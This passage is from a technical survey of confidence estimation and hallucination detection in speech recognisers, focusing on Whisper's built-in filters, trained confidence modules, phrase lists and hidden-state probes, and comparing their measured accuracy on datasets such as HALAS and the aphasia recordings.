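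Better calibration doesn't necessarily give better flags. Huo and colleagues trained a small network to find tokens that were probably overconfident and raised the temperature only for those. In loud noise, this cut the expected calibration error from 8.6 to 3.6 points, but the equal error rate only fell from 28.8% to 27.8%. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, a detector using the improved scores would miss about 28% of the wrong tokens and falsely flag about 28% of the correct ones.

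### From token scores to word scores

Readers need flags on words, but a word may consist of several tokens, whose probabilities must be combined into one score. If a word's three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.99, the product is 0.49, the minimum is 0.5 and the mean is 0.83, so the mean obscures the doubtful token. The mean also ignores the number of tokens, although Oneață and colleagues found that words with more tokens are more often wrong. In their tests, adding the log-probabilities (equivalent to multiplying the probabilities) and taking the minimum were both significantly better than averaging.

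Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *Pisets*, found the same with Whisper-large-v3 on seven Russian lectures of 20 to 40 minutes. Marking the least confident 5% of the words caught 35% of the errors, not counting words that Whisper left out. The word error rate was about 9%, so at most about two-thirds of the marked words were wrong. The researchers also tried flagging words where a second recogniser disagreed with Whisper, or where Whisper's output changed after they slowed the audio. Neither method was reliably better than Whisper's own probabilities.

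In *Modeling Confidence in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Niehues and Pham (2019) based confidence on how closely the input resembled the training data. With this measure, they found 60% of recognition errors by looking at 20% of the data.

### Training a separate confidence module

The methods described so far adjust the probabilities or combine them differently. A confidence estimation module is instead a small additional network that learns from examples which tokens are likely to be wrong. Li and colleagues built one that takes three inputs at each step: the attention mechanism's summary of the audio, the decoder's hidden state, and a vector representing the token just written. It passes them through one layer of 256 units and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The module adds 0.4% to the size of the recogniser, which stays unchanged while the module is trained.

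The labels come from aligning the recogniser's output with a correct transcript, using as few edits as possible. If the speaker said "A B C D" and the output is "A C C D", the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1. An inserted token also gets 0. Training then minimises the binary cross-entropy, where c is the label and p is the module's score:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ [c × log p + (1 − c) × log(1 − p)]

A good recogniser makes few mistakes on its own training data, so the researchers masked parts of the audio to cause more. They also trained the module on the eight best candidate transcripts for each recording. On clear audiobook recordings, the module raised the normalised cross-entropy (NCE) of the word scores from 0.269 to 0.350, with the same kind of correction applied to both sets of scores. The sudden rise in errors at high thresholds disappeared.

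The module helped more when the recogniser also used a separate language model to choose its words. The language model lowered the word error rate from 7.5% to 6.8%, but the NCE of the raw probabilities fell from 0.269 to 0.103. The module's NCE fell only to 0.337.

Labelling each token separately can mark correct words as wrong, because a word can be split into tokens in several ways. *Learning Word-Level Confidence for Subword End-to-End ASR* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recogniser that writes "morning" as "mor" and "ning" while the reference has "morn" and "ing", so both tokens are labelled 0. The paper's confidence module therefore gives one score per word, at its last token, and is trained on labels from aligning whole words with the reference. It uses attention to draw on the earlier tokens and the audio. Its inputs also include the token's log-probability and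 the four highest log-probabilities at that step.

Another version takes up to eight candidate transcripts as input, because a word that appears in many of them is more likely to be right. This restores some of the information that a lattice used to provide. The table shows the results on about 14,000 spoken queries to Google Voice Search.

| Source of the word score | AUC | Average precision for wrong words |
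|---|---|---|
| Decoder probabilities | 0.873 | 0.280 |
| Module trained on tokens | 0.885 | 0.329 |
| Module trained on words | 0.928 | 0.466 |
| Module trained on words, with eight candidates | 0.941 | 0.508 |

Google's researchers used these scores to choose which recogniser handled each utterance. The phone kept an utterance if the average confidence was above 0.85 and otherwise sent it to a server, whose older type of recogniser was better at rare names. On a set of map queries full of such names, the word error rate was 17.9% for the phone alone and 9.7% for the server alone. Combining them gave 9.6%, with 53% of the queries staying on the phone.

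Trained modules work less well on unfamiliar recordings. Jia and Van hamme built a very small one that uses only the scores and ranks from beam search. When they trained it on audiobooks, its worst calibration gap for tokens was 4.5 points on other audiobooks but 19.6 on Common Voice. Training on Common Voice reduced the Common Voice gap to 6.7. For word scores on audiobooks, the module was better calibrated than the raw probabilities but had a lower AUC (0.90 against 0.93), so an editor looking for errors might do better with the raw probabilities.

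### Words that are missing from the transcript

If a doctor says "there is no fracture" and the transcript reads "there is fracture", every word in the transcript is correct, and the missing "no" has no token to score. Researchers usually leave omissions out of their tests, as they did with lattices, so their recall figures overstate the share of errors that would be flagged for a reader.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence*, score the gaps as well as the words. A transcript of L words has L + 1 gaps, counting the start and the end. For each gap, the module predicts an average number of missing words, λ, and a Poisson distribution turns it into the chance that exactly k words are missing:

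P(k missing) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

The chance of at least one missing word is 1 − e^(−λ), or about 5% when λ is 0.05 and 70% when λ is 1.2. The module is trained on the number of missing words that the alignment finds in each gap. It also learns to predict whether the whole utterance is correct.

In one example, the recogniser missed the name "Upsal" at the start of an address and wrote "absolut" for "at". The extra training lowered the confidence of "absolut" from 0.62 to 0.24. But the confidence of "greene", which was also wrong, fell only from 0.95 to 0.92, less than that of the correct word "pa", which fell from 0.99 to 0.88. On Voice Search, adding gap prediction to the word scores reduced the typical error in estimating an utterance's accuracy from 0.226 to 0.216. This small gain doesn't show how many gaps with missing words the module found.

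Shi, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate and Reliable Confidence Estimation*, attach confidence scores to the audio instead. Their recogniser, Paraformer, gives each frame of sound a weight and opens a slot for a new character whenever the weights add up to 1. The confidence module scores every slot, including any that have no character in the transcript. In one Mandarin example, the transcript had one wrong character and one missing. The wrong character scored 0.07, the empty slot 0.05, and the rest at least 0.94. The method depends on the recogniser opening the right number of slots, so it would still not flag speech that the recogniser misses completely.

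### Whisper as its own checker

Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, turned a copy of the whole Whisper recogniser into a confidence estimator called C-Whisper. They replaced the layer that produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary with one that produces a single number. C-Whisper receives the audio and the finished transcript, and its score at the last token of each word is that word's confidence. They trained the decoder on about 1,700 hours of Common Voice and left the encoder unchanged.

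They made a small version and a large one, and compared both with Whisper's own probabilities and with a module based on the word-level design of Qiu and colleagues. All the transcripts came from Whisper-large. Common Voice was the only familiar test set. The table gives the AUC for each method.

| Test set | Word error rate | Whisper's probabilities | Trained module | C-Whisper, small | C-Whisper, large |
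|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 10.1% | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
| LibriSpeech, clear | 2.6% | 0.783 | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.922 |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 5.3% | 0.809 | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.920 |
| VoxPopuli | 7.1% | 0.736 | 0.706 | 0.733 | 0.773 |
| CHiME-6 | 25.5% | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.865 | 0.898 |
| Fleurs | 6.3% | 0.764 | 0.735 | 0.785 | 0.828 |
| French audiobooks | 8.6% | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.810 | 0.896 |
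| Italian audiobooks | 17.7% | 0.728 | 0.705 | 0.682 | 0.851 |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 7.9% | 0.794 | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.863 |

The trained module had a lower AUC than Whisper's raw probabilities on five of the eight unfamiliar sets. The large C-Whisper was best on every set, probably because it started from a network already trained on 680,000 hours of audio. It also worked on another company's recogniser without further training, with an AUC of 0.938 compared with 0.862 for that system's own scores. However, it is much larger and slower than a module, and its results vary between datasets. Its average precision for wrong words was 0.42 on VoxPopuli and 0.77 on Common Voice.

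Another approach from 2025 changes the labels. Nagarathna R, Thishyan Raj T and colleagues, in *ASR Confidence Estimation using True Class Lexical Similarity Score*, argue that labels of 0 and 1 treat a slightly misspelled word as no better than a completely wrong one. Their method, TruCLeS, uses a graded target:

target = (average probability the recogniser gave to the correct tokens) × (similarity in spelling to the correct word)

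If the speaker said "fifteen" and the recogniser wrote "fifty", three of seven letters need changing, so the similarity is about 0.57. If the recogniser gave the correct tokens an average probability of 0.35, the target is 0.57 × 0.35, or about 0.2. An inserted word has a target of 0.

On Hindi speech, TruCLeS had an expected calibration error of 1.1 points, compared with 19 for a module trained on labels of 0 and 1. On English, it improved the calibration error but worsened the normalised cross-entropy, which fell from 0.69 to 0.26. When Jia and Van hamme trained TruCLeS for their own transducer, its word scores had an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.91 for the raw probabilities.

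### All wrong words count the same

None of these comparisons tests fabrications separately. Like word error rate, their AUC and precision figures count an invented word the same as a misrecognised one, so a detector could miss every invented sentence and still score well if most errors are misrecognised words. TruCLeS gives invented words lower targets than near misses, but its tests don't report the two separately. Huo and colleagues removed obvious fabrications before they measured confidence, using signs such as a low average log-probability, which Whisper's filters also use.

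Laptev and Ginsburg also tested invented words alone. They gave their recognisers recordings of noise without speech, and the CTC network wrote about 24 words a minute. They set the threshold to flag 5% of the correct words in ordinary speech. At that setting, the best entropy measure flagged 40% of the CTC network's invented words, and multiplying the top probabilities flagged 37%. For the transducer, the best result was 39%. Even with the best measures, about three in five invented words passed as reliable.

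## Invented sentences in Whisper transcripts and the checks meant to stop them

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022, and it is still the most popular open speech recogniser. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of its large-v3 version, compared with 568,000 for the nearest open rival. Whisper checks its own output in three ways, two of which use the model's probabilities, so its invented sentences show how well confidence signals work in a widely used system.

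### Training on loosely matched audio

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues) describes how OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the transcripts that came with it. Automatic filters removed transcripts that looked machine-made or were in a different language from the audio. After training a first model, the researchers inspected the sources with high error rates and found many transcripts that covered only part of the speech or didn't line up with it. They removed these sources, but others almost certainly remained in a collection this large.

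OpenAI cut Whisper's training recordings into 30-second pieces and paired each piece with the text that fell within it. If a caption came a few seconds late, or a video ended with the caption "Thanks for watching" over music, the network was trained to produce words that weren't in the audio. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) attributes Whisper's tendency to write fluent text over silence, noise and music to such pairs. OpenAI also trained Whisper to output a no-speech token for pieces without speech, but used only a sample of those pieces.

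Early versions of Whisper also guessed speakers' names, because many web transcripts include them, and the guesses were almost always wrong. OpenAI fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without names, but it had no similar fix for invented text in general. Radford and colleagues list "complete hallucination" among the remaining errors, along with repeated phrases and missing words at the start or end of a segment.

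### What happened to speakers with aphasia

The study by Koenecke and colleagues, who found the invented mixing bowl, drew attention to the harm. They used recorded interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They cut nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran every segment through Whisper twice. Manual review confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4%. These segments produced 312 transcripts with inventions, about 1.2% of the 26,280 transcripts from both runs.

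The researchers judged 38% of the 312 invented passages to be harmful. About 19% of the 312 contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes; 13% invented names, relationships or illnesses; and 8% imitated a video presenter or sent the reader to a website. In one case, a speaker describing a picture said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

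Inventions appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap remained in a comparison of people of similar age, sex, race and education. Pauses probably explain part of it. On average, 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% in the control group. Inventions were more common in recordings with a larger silent share, even after allowing for aphasia. Silence would still make a poor flag, because its share was similar in recordings with inventions (29%) and without them (26%).

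The true rate was probably higher, because the researchers searched for text that differed between the two runs and so missed any invention that was the same in both. In December 2023, after an update to Whisper, they ran the 187 segments again and found inventions in only 12. They also found one new case in a random sample of 250 other segments.

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. They found no comparable invented text and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had picked these segments because Whisper failed on them, which favoured the other services.

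Later work found invented text in the output of many speech recognisers. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025), Atwany, Waheed and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors of 20 recognisers. Whisper large-v3 invented text in 0.3% of clear audiobook clips, 10.1% of meeting clips and 17.6% of air-traffic control clips. For SeamlessM4T-large, a model from Meta, the rates were 46.2% on meetings and 62.3% on air-traffic control. These labels are rough, since the language model's labels matched a human annotator's in 60% of cases, while two humans agreed in 71%. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer systems on files containing only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR for 29.3%.

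### Why published rates differ so much

Even for audio without speech, where any text is invented, studies report very different rates for how often Whisper large-v3 produces text. The rates in the table range from 40% to 100%.

| Study | Audio | What counts as an invention | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* | 301,317 files without speech | Any text | 40.3% |
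| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | Any word | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 clips of voice-free sounds | Any word | 89.9% |

Whisper invents text even more often when given city noise. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, ran large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, which has 8,732 clips of up to four seconds, and got text for 99.97% of them. The text was just "so" for 55.2% of the clips, and only 8.5% of the inventions were longer than five tokens. The 99.97% rate overstates the danger to a reader, because a stray "so" does far less damage than an invented sentence about a patient.

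Wang and colleagues also tried a CTC recogniser, which works frame by frame, and it wrote text for 13.5% of the same clips. The comparison fits the earlier argument that tying words to frames makes a recogniser less likely to invent text, although the two systems also differ in training data.

### The three built-in checks

Whisper calculates three numbers for each piece of audio it transcribes. Mintlify's documentation of the transcription function gives the default thresholds.

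The threshold for the average log-probability of the tokens is −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37 (e⁻¹). The no-speech probability is the probability Whisper gives to the no-speech token before it starts writing, and its threshold is 0.6. The compression ratio is the length of the text divided by its length after gzip compression. Repeated phrases compress well, so a ratio above 2.4 suggests that the decoder is stuck in a loop.

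Whisper tries again when an attempt has a low average log-probability or a high compression ratio. The first attempt uses a temperature of 0, which always favors the most probable text. Each retry raises the temperature by 0.2, up to 1.0, and draws tokens at random from the model's probability distribution. Whisper keeps the first attempt that passes, or the last one if none does.

Only one rule removes text altogether:

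discard the segment if no-speech probability > 0.6 and average log-probability < −1

Whisper treats a segment as silence only if it meets both the no-speech probability condition and the log-probability condition. Radford and colleagues found that the no-speech probability alone couldn't reliably identify segments without speech, and that adding the log-probability condition helped. On seven sets of long recordings, the combined rule lowered the average word error rate from 10.6% to 10.2%. The retries made no difference to the average. OpenAI's later code correction, *Bugfix*, applied the same logic to retries, so a segment that fails only because it is repetitive no longer counts as silence.

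Readers of a finished transcript don't see these numbers, but developers can get them from OpenAI's paid service. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Create transcription*, the sentence "The beach was a popular spot on a hot summer day" has an average log-probability of −0.29, a no-speech probability of 0.01 and a compression ratio of 1.24. The table compares it with three hypothetical cases.

| Segment | No-speech probability | Average log-probability | Result |
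|---|---|---|---|
| The beach sentence | 0.01 | −0.29 | Kept |
| Hesitant text over silence | 0.80 | −1.30 | Discarded |
| Confident text over silence | 0.80 | −0.30 | Kept |
| Hesitant text over noise that resembles speech | 0.30 | −1.30 | Retried, then kept |

In the third case, Whisper assigns a high probability to silence, but the rule still keeps the text because the words were also probable. A stock phrase such as "Thank you for watching" can easily score that high, since "watching" is easy to predict after "Thank you for", even without any audio. The phrase also passes the repetition check because it is short and contains no repeated text.

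Some software that runs Whisper leaves the checks out. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users, offers none of the three thresholds.

### Inventions that follow real speech

The checks are even weaker against the kind of invention Koenecke and colleagues found, in which Whisper transcribes a real sentence and then adds words nobody said. The recording contains speech, so the no-speech probability should be low, and the silence rule then can't apply, however low Whisper's confidence in the added words.

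The log-probability check averages the real and invented words together. Suppose Whisper writes 12 tokens of real speech with a probability of 0.9 each, then four invented tokens with a probability of 0.2 each. The average log-probability is (12 × −0.105 + 4 × −1.609) / 16 = −0.48, well above the −1 cutoff, so the check misses the invented words. A separate score for each word would have exposed them.

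Retries may have produced some of the inventions in the study. Koenecke and colleagues were surprised that the invented text changed between runs, because they had left the temperature at 0. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service at that setting raises the temperature automatically when the log-probability is too low. Some of the changing text therefore probably came from segments that failed a check and were retried with random sampling until an attempt passed. If so, the check detected a problem, but the program responded by producing a more confident transcript instead of warning anyone. The sample response includes the temperature of the accepted attempt, so a developer could flag every segment where it is above 0.

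OpenAI later added a setting that uses low word probabilities and unusual word durations to identify suspicious segments, and skips those with silence around them. It is off by default and needs word-level timing, which adds 20% to 30% to the processing time.

### How many clips pass the filter

Aparin and colleagues tested the silence rule on 26,963 clips from three collections of everyday sounds and background noise. Before they modified the model, 72.63% of the clips passed the rule with Whisper small and 86.88% with large-v3. Large-v3 did better than small on FSD50K, where 75% of clips passed compared with 82% for small, but much worse on UrbanSound8K, where about 96% passed compared with 67%.

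The paper calls these figures hallucination rates, but it doesn't examine the text. It counts a clip as a fabrication if

no-speech probability < 0.6 or average log-probability > −1

which is the silence rule turned around. A clip therefore counts as a fabrication because it passed the filter, whether Whisper wrote a paragraph, the word "so" or a full stop. The figures measure how often the filter fails to reject non-speech, and say nothing about how many of the results would mislead a reader. The same definition supplies the labels for the paper's detectors, which learn to predict the filter's decision and not a human judgement of the transcript.

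A less serious weakness is that the full test set uses the unfiltered version of FSD50K, in which about 1,100 of the 10,231 clips have labels for speech, music or human sounds. Some of the text could therefore be a correct transcription. Removing those clips lowers the rates on FSD50K by only about one percentage point.

Requiring a low log-probability as well as a high no-speech probability before discarding text seems to matter a great deal. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, also tested Whisper on UrbanSound8K with the no-speech threshold at 0.6. They counted any text left after filtering and found it for 12.3% of clips with the small model and 76.1% with large-v3. They describe a filter that discards text whenever the no-speech probability is above the threshold, whatever the log-probability. This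 probably explains much of the difference from Aparin's 67% and 96%, although the two teams may also have used different settings. With the small model, the two-condition rule may therefore keep most of the text that the no-speech probability alone would remove, because the model is confident in the wording.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala point out that one decoder produces both the text and the two confidence signals used to check it. When the decoder mistakes noise for speech, both signals can be wrong together. *Residual Stream Contrast*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues in its abstract that confidence doesn't test whether a transcript depended on the audio, since a transcript can remain plausible without it.

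The three numbers do no better when a classifier learns how to combine them. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) trained a classifier on the three numbers and got an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 23.6%. If precision and recall were equal, the classifier would have missed about three-quarters of the inventions, and about three-quarters of its flags would have been wrong. The paper concludes that the numbers can't distinguish inventions from the general effects of poor audio, and uses the decoder's hidden states instead.

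A stricter filter removes more inventions but also deletes real speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala altered large-v3's hidden states to raise the no-speech probability, but only for clips where that probability was already at least 0.05. In their tuning data, the share of noise clips with text fell from 41.9% to 8.2%, and the filter wrongly rejected 1.85% of real speech clips. Applying the change to every clip removed more inventions but made the filter reject 9.7% of the speech. The researchers suggest keeping doubtful segments and flagging them for review, which would make a false alarm much less harmful than a deletion.

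### Lists of recurring phrases

Whisper often invents the same phrases when it transcribes noise. In the 301,317 files of *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, two phrases made up about 35% of the invented outputs. The researchers collected the frequent phrases into a "bag of hallucinations", which a program can use to search a finished transcript for them. Typical entries are polite acknowledgements, subtitle endings and fillers. Zolkepli has since compiled 40,891 such phrases in 100 languages.

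Unlike a confidence score, a list works however probable the phrase was, and it needs no access to the model. But people do say "thank you", so a program that deletes every match will delete some real speech. It would be safer to flag matches, or to delete them only where a separate voice detector finds no speech. Voice detectors make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 61% for one detector, Silero, on a collection of environmental sounds, so it could mistake nearly 40% of such clips for speech.

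The list is also least useful against the most harmful inventions. It can catch "Thank you for watching" after a sentence about Cinderella, but no list would contain a new sentence like the one about the blood-soaked stroller. Only 8% of the inventions in the aphasia study were in the category that includes thanking viewers and imitating presenters.

### Sudden drops in confidence

Both the silence rule and the phrase list ignore how confidence changes from word to word. In *Detecting Whisper Hallucinations with Local Confidence Contrasts*, Corpataux, Scius-Bertrand and Wolf (2026) use a signal called "local confidence drop", which measures sudden dips in confidence between neighbouring tokens. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.93, 0.40 and 0.92, their average log-probability of −0.28 looks normal, but the third token's probability is much lower than its neighbours'.

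The researchers fed this measure, Whisper's confidence and other information about the context into a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. On FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in many languages, the classifier reached an average precision of 0.64, significantly better than their baseline.

The score of 0.64 is precision averaged over all levels of recall, not the share of inventions the classifier found. Random flagging would score about the same as the share of items that are errors, so 0.64 would be impressive if 5% were errors and modest if half were.

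Corpataux and colleagues describe their method as error detection, and the 0.64 also doesn't separate invented words from misrecognised ones. Most of the errors were probably misrecognitions, because clear read speech seldom triggers inventions. Zolkepli searched several collections for long runs of repeated tokens and for words where a voice detector found no speech. The search found one case among 8,000 clips in a collection of carefully prepared read speech, and 4,376 cases in AudioSet, a collection of unedited YouTube clips.

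The researchers argue that inventions show up as breaks in the local context. This is plausible for the first invented word, where the text stops matching the audio. But each later word follows naturally from the one before, so the model's confidence may recover. A detector that looks for drops in confidence could then flag the start of an invented sentence and miss the rest.

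## Detecting invented words in real recorded speech

Probes on Whisper's hidden states can detect almost perfectly when a recording contains no speech. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, trained a probe on the decoder's state at the position of the first word, using 630 clips of silence, noise or music and 430 clips of speech. From the decoder's first layer onwards, the probe had an AUC of 1.00 for all six sizes of Whisper they tried. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, got 100% accuracy on a similar task with 800 clips, although they concentrated on noise that Whisper had turned into coherent words. The speech and the noise came from different collections, so the probes may partly have learned to tell the collections apart.

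Such probes don't help with invented words that follow real speech, like the blood-soaked stroller. Borodin and colleagues leave these cases out because "no clean detector exists" to label them, so someone has to listen to the recordings.

### The HALAS recordings

Barański and colleagues paid ten annotators to listen to clips from a public collection of earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. The collection has 119 hours of English from speakers in 27 countries, cut into 57,390 segments. The researchers ran seven speech recognisers, four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models, on every segment. They calculated the word error rate between each pair of transcripts, treating one as correct, and chose from the segments where the recognisers disagreed most. After the annotators rejected unusable audio, 3,611 clips remained.

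Two annotators independently marked the words in each clip that matched nothing in the audio, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The annotators worked from the audio rather than the collection's own transcripts, which they often found to be wrong.

All seven recognisers invented words, in 21.4% to 43.8% of the clips (23.8% for Whisper large-v3). Most inventions were short and repetitive. On average, a recogniser's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its inventions, and the top 30 made up 75%. All seven invented "you", "okay" and "thank you". A language model still rated more than a quarter of Whisper large-v3's inventions as seriously distorting the meaning.

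Some invented words appeared in transcripts that were otherwise nearly perfect, with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, or one word in 16. Many clips last less than a second, and a stray "you" in the transcript of a speech fragment is a different problem from an invented sentence. The researchers therefore limited the 745 test clips to those longer than a second with at least three words.

### Judging the text alone

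*From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, which reported an F1 score of 23.6% for Whisper's three built-in numbers, used HALAS to compare other detectors for Whisper large-v3. Each detector classifies whether a clip's transcript contains invented words, but does not have to locate them.

The simplest detectors measure properties of the text. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* found that the most useful single measure was the number of characters per second of audio, with an AUC of 0.68. Invented text is often longer than anything a person could have said during the clip. Perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to a small language model, had an AUC of 0.66. The rate of repeated phrases was no better than guessing.

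A detector that flagged the phrases Whisper most often invents had an AUC of only 0.54, even though a few phrases account for most inventions. The AUC was probably low because people on the calls also say many of those phrases. It rose to 0.78 when the detector could also check that the phrase was missing from a correct transcript.

Combinations of measures also worked better with a correct transcript. A classifier built from many small decision trees had an F1 of 62.8% when its measures included comparisons with a correct transcript, and 37.7% when they didn't. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose language model, to find inventions. It reached 58.7% with the correct transcript, a list of typical Whisper inventions and ten worked examples, but only 32.8% without the correct transcript. The wording of a fluent invention gives little sign that it is invented, so a model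 that is better at interpreting text is little better at detecting it.

### A probe that fell from 93% to 53%

Hidden states looked much more promising in 2025. Glazer and colleagues trained a linear probe on the state of Whisper's decoder at the end-of-text token, which the model writes when it has finished. On clear audiobook recordings, a probe at layer 22 of 32 distinguished transcripts with no errors from those with the highest word error rates with 93.4% accuracy. On Common Voice, its accuracy was 88.1%. The audiobook test set was small, with about 90 transcripts, judging by the accuracies in the paper's appendix.

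Barański and colleagues say they replicated this method exactly, and they describe the same design, a linear classifier on the decoder's state after the end-of-text token. They used layer 21, which may be the same layer counted from zero, and retrained the probe on HALAS. Its precision was 57.8%, its recall 49.1% and its F1 53.1%. Using three layers instead of one raised the F1 to 56.1%.

The two headline numbers are different measures, but comparing accuracies would be more misleading. The published figures imply that about 15% of Whisper large-v3's test transcripts contained invented words, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been about 85% accurate. The probe's accuracy on HALAS was only slightly higher, at 87.1%, although that seems close to 93.4%.

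The rarity of inventions in HALAS explains part of the fall. If half the clips had contained inventions, the same probe at the same threshold would have had an F1 of about 63% and an accuracy of about 71%. The rest of the gap comes mainly from the choice of test cases. Glazer and colleagues compared perfect transcripts with terrible ones and left out everything in between. A probe could pass that test by detecting that the audio was hard for Whisper to transcribe, whatever kind of mistake resulted. Detecting difficulty helps much less in HALAS, because nearly every recording is difficult and transcripts without inventions still contain many misheard words.

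A high error rate is also a poor substitute for a label made by listening to the audio. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, tested a rule that flags a transcript mainly when it shares no run of four words with the correct one. The rule flagged 185 transcripts from one recogniser and 116 from another, but a language model that compared the texts found fluent inventions in only 1 and 8 of them, respectively. Some of these are debatable, such as one in which "look like a dinosaur" became "look like a diamond sword", which an annotator listening to the audio might well call a mishearing.

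Barański and colleagues also tested their HALAS-trained probe on speech mixed with other sounds, counting any inserted word as an invention. The F1 rose to 72.4%, and they conclude that HALAS is the harder test. But most of the improvement came from inventions being three times as common as in HALAS; about 46% of the clips must have contained them. With equal numbers of transcripts with and without inventions, the probe's accuracy would have been about 73%, hardly better than the 71% on HALAS. It also wrongly flagged about 32% of the clips without inventions, compared with 6% on HALAS.

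### Following the hidden states through a whole transcript

*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* recorded Whisper's hidden states at every token, not only at the end-of-text token, and gave the whole sequence to a small recurrent network that processes it in both directions. Because this detector needs the complete sequence, it can flag a clip before anyone reads the transcript but can't interrupt Whisper while it is inventing words.

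Among simple probes on each layer, those at layers 14 to 16 did best, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.82, and those at the first six and last five layers did clearly worse. Averaging the states over a transcript worked better than taking their highest values. The researchers infer that an invention shifts the states over a stretch of text rather than causing an isolated spike. If so, a detector that checks only for a sudden change at one token will miss part of the signal.

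On the test clips, the recurrent network had a precision of 58.1%, a recall of 66.7%, an F1 of 62.1% and an AUC of 0.85. The paper's text also gives 65.5% for these clips, but that number matches its cross-validation on the training clips, not its table of test results. The table below compares the detectors.

| Detector for Whisper large-v3 on HALAS | Needs a correct transcript? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
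| Whisper's three built-in numbers | No | 23.6% |
| Language model | No | 32.8% |
| Text measures | No | 37.7% |
| Probe at the end-of-text token | No | 53.1% |
| Recurrent network over all tokens | No | 62.1% |
| Language model | Yes | 58.7% |
| Text measures | Yes | 62.8% |
| Text measures and recurrent network combined | Yes | 68.3% |

The combined detector has the best score, and its precision of 71.0% would make its flags noticeably more reliable. But it needs a correct transcript, and a reader who has one doesn't need the warning, so the detector is useful only for evaluating recognisers. Among detectors that can flag text before people read it, the best result is 62.1%.

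The text measures, the language model and the recurrent network all missed the same 12% of inventions, almost all of them single function words such as "was" or "The". All three caught the same 39%, mostly inventions of several words. The recurrent network found 59% of single-word inventions, and its overall recall rose to 75% on clips longer than eight seconds, which gave it more tokens to work with. A missed "the" rarely misleads anyone, but a missed one-word invention can matter if the word is "not" or a number.

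### False alarms on ordinary recordings

Estimating the recurrent network's precision on ordinary recordings requires its false positive rate. The paper doesn't give one, but its other figures determine it. Let p be the share of test clips with inventions. The recurrent network misses a third of them, or 0.333p. Its precision means that it raises 0.721 false alarms for every correct flag, or 0.481p in all. Its accuracy of 87.7% means that these two kinds of mistake add up to 12.3% of the clips:

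0.333p + 0.481p = 0.123, so p ≈ 0.151

false positive rate = (0.481 × 0.151) / (1 − 0.151) ≈ 8.6%

Suppose 1% of clips have invented words in their transcripts, roughly the rate in the aphasia recordings. Out of 1,000 clips, the detector would catch about 7 of the 10 with invented words and falsely flag about 85 of the other 990, so about 7% of its flags would be right. For half its flags to be right while still catching the same 7, it could falsely flag only about 0.7% of the clips without invented words.

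The false alarm rate might be lower on ordinary audio. The clips in HALAS are hard recordings full of misheard words, which probably cause more false alarms than clean speech would. Measuring the difference would require a large sample of ordinary transcripts that people have checked by ear.

### When attention loses its place

The attention weights that a recogniser gives to each part of the recording are another internal signal. In many recognisers, some attention heads, the parallel units that compute these weights, put their highest weights on steadily later parts of the audio as the text advances. They may stop doing so when the recogniser invents words.

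Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, studied this in Voxtral-3B and Qwen-2-Audio, two language models that take audio as input. They show one head in Voxtral that follows the speech during a correct transcription but falls back to the first moments of the recording during an invention. They turned such patterns into four measures:

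- the share of attention that goes to the audio instead of the text written so far
- the similarity between the audio attention at one token and the next, which rises when a head is stuck
- the spread of attention over the audio
- the spread of attention over the text

They averaged each head's measures over the transcript and trained a linear classifier on these averages. On VoxPopuli, a set of recordings from the European Parliament, the classifier had an F1 of 0.64 for Voxtral, compared with 0.42 for the average entropy of its tokens. For Qwen the gain was smaller, from 0.50 to 0.56.

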